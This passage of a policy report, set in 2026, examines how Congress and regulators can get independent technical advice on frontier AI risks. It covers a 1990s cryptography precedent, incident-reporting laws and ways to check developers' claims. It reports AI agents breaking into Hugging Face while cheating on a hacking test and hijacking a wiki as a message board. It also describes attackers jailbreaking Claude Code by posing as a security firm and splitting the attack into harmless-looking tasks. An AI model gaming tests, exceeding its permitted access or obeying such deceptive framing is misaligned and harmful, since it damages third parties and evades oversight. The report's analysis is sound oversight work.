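The resulting committee had 16 members, including a retired senior NSA official, a former attorney general, the cryptographer Martin Hellman and executives from technology companies and a bank. Thirteen of the members received security clearances. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the full committee met for 23 days, heard classified briefings, held public sessions and reviewed nearly a hundred emails from the public. Outside reviewers then criticised a draft.

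The committee tried to ask the questions that a suspicious member of the public would have asked. It admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld something, but gave two reasons for thinking that none had. Several members had long experience of the agencies' secret work, and nothing in the briefings contradicted what they knew. The agencies also had a strong incentive to present their best evidence. The second reason is stronger, because former insiders may share an agency's blind spots. An agency that wants to win an argument is unlikely to hide facts that support its case, though it might hide facts that do not.

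The cleared members agreed that the public could debate cryptography policy reasonably without classified information, and the report had no classified annex. Secret details mattered to officials who had to "decide tomorrow what to do in a specific case", but not to the general direction of policy. For example, an official dealing with a particular country needs to know what its spies are doing, while someone writing the general rules needs to know only that some countries will be friendly and others hostile.

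The same distinction applies to Fable 5. The White House said that details of the jailbreak were classified, and those details may have mattered to whether the model should stay online that weekend. But Congress can debate in public whether the government should have the power to take a model offline, what evidence it should need and how a company can appeal, because the classified details are much less relevant to those questions.

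The National Research Council made six main recommendations:

1. No law should ban any form of encryption within the United States.
2. The government and Congress should make policy through open public discussion.
3. Policy should follow the needs of users and the market more closely.
4. The government should relax export controls progressively but not abolish them. Products with 56-bit keys should be easy to export.
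5. The government should help police and intelligence agencies adapt, and try key escrow for its own uses before promoting it aggressively to others.
6. The government should find a way to promote information security in the private sector.

The government at first followed only part of the advice. In October 1996, five months after the report, Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export products with 56-bit encryption, the level the committee had recommended, but only for two years and only if they promised to develop key recovery. This was a renamed form of escrow, which the committee had warned against promoting. The following year, the director of the FBI asked for compulsory key recovery in products sold in the United States, which conflicted with the committee's first recommendation. The administration did not adopt his position.

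The government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000, it issued rules that allowed exports of most products after a technical review, whatever their key length, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Congress passed none of the main encryption bills it considered. The committee probably had some influence, but companies were also lobbying hard, and a 1999 study found more than 800 foreign encryption products on sale.

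The committee's most specific technical advice became outdated fastest. A 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as long to break as a 40-bit key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. In 1996, a 56-bit key looked adequate for most businesses, but by July 1998 a privacy group had shown that it could break one for less than $250,000. The principle that the government should relax controls as technology changed held up much better than the advice on key length.

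### What Congress has now

After closing its own office, Congress turned increasingly to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. In 2002 the GAO completed a trial assessment of biometric technology for border security, with advice from 35 outside experts. It produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year. The old office had produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents in two decades. Many of those were short, so the totals are not directly comparable, but the GAO was clearly doing much less of this work. In 2019 the GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

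The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members of Congress and writes background reports, including the one on controlling advanced AI that described the government's powers over Anthropic. It can explain the law quickly, but it does not test models. Fellowships also bring scientists into congressional offices for about a year, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973. If a senator's office happens to have a fellow who understands cyber ranges, that fellow can tell the senator within an hour which questions to ask.

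Hearings are faster than reports, but Congress depends on whoever testifies. On 4 June 2026, eight days before the order against Fable 5, a House subcommittee heard from Meserole of the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum. He advised strengthening existing channels between developers and government, which he said would be faster than creating new institutions. He may be right about speed, but those channels carry what developers choose to share, and Bartlett had complained about that dependence.

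Meserole also told the subcommittee that policymakers' awareness of the trend in AI's cyber capabilities had been "relatively low". He cited no survey, so his remark is an informed impression. Measuring awareness properly would require asking congressional staff questions with known answers, such as whether AISI's simulated networks had defenders, or what uplift means. The staff would need to be chosen at random, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI probably know more about it than their colleagues. If 60% of 200 staff answered correctly, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

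Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* argues for a revival, and *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office*, from Harvard's Ash Center, considers how to structure a successor. A study that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration instead recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office for a science adviser. The study did not evaluate reopening the old office, so its advice is weak evidence against doing so.

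### Advice that takes a year and decisions that take a day

An 18-month study of AI's hacking ability would be badly out of date when it was published. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows about fourteenfold in 18 months. But much of what an official needs to know changes more slowly. A study could establish how many water companies run a vulnerable program, how long they take to install patches, which laws let the government restrict a model, and who would lose access if it did. Then, when a warning arrived, the official would mainly need to learn what the new model or jailbreak added to attackers' existing tools. CAISI could test that in days if it had a suitable set of tasks ready.

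Advisers can also start work before anyone requests it. Carter's work was about half finished when two senators asked for it, so they could have it within months. The office could have kept that head start and avoided some of the trouble by appointing a small panel at the start and agreeing on a clearance procedure with the Pentagon.

The cryptography committee lost more time to preparation than to argument about any single question. Ten months passed between the law and the signing of the contract, and the last member's clearance came through about five months after the first meeting. Congress could avoid most of that delay by keeping a standing panel of outside experts who already have clearances and contracts. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers in November 2026 showed how quickly outside experts can work, but they had no official access to the secret weaknesses,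 which a standing panel could have examined too. Panel members would need fixed terms to keep them from becoming too dependent on the agencies that brief them, and some should come from outside both government and the AI companies.

Congress rarely has to decide in a day. The executive branch imposed the controls on Fable 5, and Congress's role was to question that decision afterwards and consider whether the law should change. A year is a reasonable time to study whether export controls should cover remote access to a model. If such a study had existed by June, the four House members who wrote to the commerce secretary could have compared his order with options Congress had already examined.

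A panel could help with the faster decisions only if officials consulted it, and they apparently did not consult CAISI about withdrawing Fable 5. Congress could require the president to give the panel the technical evidence within a few days of restricting a model, and to send the panel's answer to the relevant committees. The government could still act at once in an emergency, but officials would know that independent experts would check their reasons that week.

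## What developers should tell governments

A panel of experts with security clearances could check the government's reasons for restricting a model, but much of the evidence would still come from the company that built it. Before a release, the developer decides who hears about a dangerous ability, when, and in how much detail. People disagree about whether officials should welcome these briefings from developers, give them less weight than independent tests, or replace them with a legal duty to report.

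### Whether to listen

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum favour briefing governments early. Their best argument is that only the developer has the model. In March 2026, hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have measured how well Mythos Preview built exploits, so an official who ignored the company would have had no better source.

A developer can tell governments only what it has noticed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. During those days, officials could have learned more from Hugging Face than from OpenAI.

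Others see such briefings as lobbying. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator alarmed by an Anthropic report that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, but that the dominant technology companies that supply it have their own interests at stake. The natural remedy is for officials to rely on their own tests or on those of third parties.

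The best reply is that an interested party can still be right, and that independent testers need the developer's help. AISI confirmed Anthropic's central claim about Mythos, and did so quickly only because Anthropic had given it the model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that would shield them from competitors. That history is less reassuring about Anthropic than about the industry as a whole, because Anthropic openly asks for binding rules.

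Supporters of a legal reporting duty don't want disclosure to depend on a company's goodwill or its standing with the president. They include New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, and the sponsors of the state's law, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect Congress to set reporting rules eventually too. They argue that without such rules, officials will act on whatever they happen to hear about, and whatever developers conceal will go unregulated. Anthropic also wants rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

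According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that California's law would make developers spend time on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms. This objection is weaker now that AI agents have attacked real companies. A more serious problem is that a legal duty applies only to what legislators thought to define, and California's definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

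### Research on industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned managing the information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned companies' social prestige, and seven mentioned the media.

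These numbers show how many experts named each channel, not how much influence it gave companies. The seventeen people were also chosen for their expertise, so they are not a random sample. But their answers fit what happened in 2026, when bank chiefs were at the Treasury on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. A company's private warning about its own model sets the agenda even if the warning is entirely true.

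The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Sacks and LeCun instead feared that it would lead to rules strict enough to crush start-ups or open models.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines how public comments introduce evidence to regulators, cites *A Bias Towards Business?* by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006). The 2006 paper compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules with the changes agencies then made. Agencies appeared to move their final rules towards what businesses wanted, but not towards what other commenters wanted. This does not prove that businesses had captured the agencies, because businesses may sometimes have had better arguments.

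In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner described how a company can send an agency so much technical material that the agency's staff and outside critics can't process it, and only the company can follow the discussion. Developers who promise to brief governments "fully" could do this unintentionally. Five pages on how testers ran an experiment and what failed would help a small agency more than 300 pages that arrive the day before a decision.

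Developers could also report their findings separately from their policy requests. If Anthropic sent its test results to CAISI and its views on regulation to the White House, evaluators could check the results without first having to judge the views.

### What the law requires

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

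| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | "Critical safety incidents", and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Much the same | "Serious incidents" and possible corrective measures |
| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
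| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

In both states, developers send a 24-hour warning to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains for California. Only the largest developers must send the summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

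California's definition of an incident is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The about 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody. A deputy director of the emergency office told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI once fought the law but has since asked California to toughen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

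The public cannot obtain California's confidential reports through records requests, and even the governor and legislators may get versions without what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The state's emergency office handles the reports through its cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. People who defend networks should be able to follow an account of a break-in, but they would find it much harder to judge a developer's summary of catastrophic risk, because SB 53 does not give them a laboratory to test the model in.

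According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's shorter deadline starts when a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer cannot wait for its investigation to finish before reporting. The report can be brief. IRMI lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. An expert would have to ask for more information to check the developer's account.

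It is too early to know how well New York's new office will assess these reports. The Department of Financial Services has long supervised banks and insurers, so it has useful regulatory experience, but not with frontier models. The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate AI systems independently and help review companies' safety plans, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will require outside safety audits from January.

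European law is broader but vaguer. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, X signed only its safety chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

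OpenAI's reports show how much the word "serious" leaves open to interpretation. The company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident before telling the public. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had also targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm an attempt to exploit a flaw. The European Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). Euractiv also listed the agents' takeover of a German wiki, which they used as a message board, as unreported. OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when.

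Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably did not, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The exemption is harder to apply here because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Küsters's case would be stronger if neither model had been released, although an unreleased model can do just as much damage.

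The AI Office has more people able to read a report than either state is known to have. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that it employs over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the evaluators. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports them. The think tank Pour Demain still recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

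According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can also demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some covered security, monitoring and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Euronews reported that by mid-October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

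These duties mostly concern things that have already gone wrong. They would have given federal officials little warning about Mythos, which had harmed nobody when Anthropic began briefing them. California's summaries of internal risk come closest to an early warning, but they go to a state emergency office, which does not defend federal networks or the country's banks. The summaries can also be three months apart, and at the pace AISI measured, the length of tasks a model can handle grows by more than half in that time. Congress could fill the gap by requiring developers to report a large jump in capability to CAISI within days, provided that it defined the jump by a measured result and not by the developer's opinion.

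### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) prompted LeCun's remark. Anthropic wrote that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless.

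Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' internet addresses or hashes of their files that other organisations can look for in their own records. A bank could have used them to check whether the same group had accessed its systems, and other security companies could have tested the attribution to China. Anthropic did not name the victims either, so readers could not confirm any of the intrusions.

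There were reasons to leave some of this out. Victims often want to stay anonymous, and the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, whose hashes would also turn up in harmless security tests. Internet addresses would still have been useful. A developer that does not want to publish them can give them to CISA or the National Cyber Security Centre and let the agency confirm publicly that it has them.

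But indicators would not have settled the most important claim, which was about how much of the work Claude did. A victim can see from its records that somebody broke in, and perhaps that the intruder worked at machine speed, but only Anthropic could see Claude's share of the work. That percentage also depends on what one counts. If a campaign takes 1,000 actions and people perform five of them, choosing the target and approving the theft of data, Claude has performed 99.5% of the actions. But an official who wants to know whether a novice could run such a campaign needs to know what the people did. Anthropic could have let a government evaluator read a random sample of the records and make her own estimate of Claude's share.

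To Anthropic's credit, it admitted that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, which made the model look less formidable. It also promptly corrected its announcement, where it had first written that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had actually made thousands of requests, often several per second. An official who had already repeated the first figure would still have overstated the speed several hundredfold.

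The attack on Hugging Face was easier to check because Hugging Face was a named victim with its own records. In July, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* complained that almost everything known about the attack came from the company responsible. METR published an investigation in August, and officials could then compare accounts from the company, Hugging Face and METR, which had different interests.

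### An adviser in court with the government

Anthropic was suing the government during most of the 2026 events. It dates the dispute to September 2025, when the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

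In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might fail to engage. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

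In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

The appeals court's reasoning gives developers a reason to tell governments less. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. CAISI needs to know how a model's refusals work to test its safeguards, but a cautious company lawyer might now advise against explaining them to the government in writing.

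The dispute also made Anthropic's warnings harder to interpret. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It therefore stood to gain if other agencies came to see it as indispensable, and its briefings on Mythos had that effect. But the briefings were also largely accurate, so officials who dismissed them because of the lawsuit would have made a worse mistake than those who took them at face value.

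In practice, Anthropic and the government kept talking. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* explained that Anthropic could still work with civilian agencies after a first round of rulings in the spring. Even the NSA used Mythos. These dealings depended on people on both sides choosing to cooperate. A legal duty to report would be more reliable, because it would apply whether or not the company was in court, and officials would have less reason to see its reports as attempts to win favour.

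Such a law should also limit how the government can use what it learns. The European Commission's reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Congress could go further and bar agencies from using safety reports in contract disputes, with an exception for false statements.

### Anthropic's offers of 30 June

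On the day the government lifted the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic offered designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff would work alongside government evaluators. The company also promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, dedicated teams for joint work, and evaluations and tools that officials could apply to other developers. It would share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them.

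The government still controlled which partners could use Mythos 5, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be generous, but its offers are valuable. Engineers who know a model can help testers avoid underestimating it because of a bad setup, and advance copies of threat reports would let agencies ask for indicators of compromise before publication.

Each offer creates a different kind of dependence. Early access is the least troubling, since testers need it anyway and a law could guarantee it. Accepting staff is riskier, because an engineer who sees the government's secret tasks could tell colleagues what to train for, or persuade evaluators that a worrying result came from a mistake in the test.

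Tests donated by a developer could favour that developer's models. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but not at capture-the-flag tasks. The choice of test can therefore change which company's model looks more dangerous, even if nobody cheats. A government that takes tests from one developer should take them from several, and write some itself.

Governments mostly don't need free computing power for routine tests. At AISI's average of about $10 an attempt, ten attempts at each of its 70 puzzles would cost $7,000. Ten attempts at each of its two simulated networks, at roughly $425 for a full run with Mythos Preview, would add $8,500. The total is less than 0.2% of CAISI's $10 million budget. Donated computing power makes more sense for long research projects and large-scale attacks on safeguards, which cost far more. But CAISI should pay for any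 test that could affect what the government does about the donor's model. Otherwise a company could respond to an unwelcome result by withdrawing the computing power needed to confirm it.

New York will require large developers to pay a share of the state's costs of administering their disclosure statements, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Because the payment is mandatory, a company cannot withdraw it over a finding it dislikes. Congress could fund CAISI's tests in the same way.

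### Rules for borrowed experts

Governments cannot solve the problem by refusing to deal with anyone from industry. A rule against hiring from developers would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, including Collin Burns, who was briefly CAISI's director. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading companies can earn millions. One of the office's early recruits came from Google.

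Written rules for secondments would do less damage. An Anthropic engineer could help CAISI set up Claude and then leave before the scoring. She should not see secret tasks or work on a competitor's model, and should wait some months before joining a team that trains models to do well on similar tests. American criminal law already bars federal employees from official matters in which they have a financial interest, but the law may not cover an engineer who works beside them while staying on Anthropic's payroll. Her secondment agreement would have to impose the same limits.

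Declarations of interest should cover shares a person holds or is due to receive, recent employers, consulting fees and talks about future jobs. Outside reviewers should make them too, including those a developer chooses. Anthropic, for example, chose Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's finding in June.

Declarations help an official decide how much to doubt an expert, but somebody else has to repeat the work to check whether the expert is right. To make this possible, a developer should hand over the exact version of the model, the instructions it received, the limits on time and computing, the number of attempts, and both the failures and the successes.

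The government laboratory should then choose what to repeat. Suppose a developer reports 181 working exploits, as Anthropic did for Firefox's JavaScript engine in April. The laboratory could pick 20 at random and run them on clean copies of the program. If a fifth of the 181 did not work, all 20 would succeed only about 1% of the time, so 20 successes would be strong evidence against large-scale exaggeration. To find out whether the model had built the exploits without help, the laboratory would also have to give it some of the same flaws and let it try again with no one from the company present.
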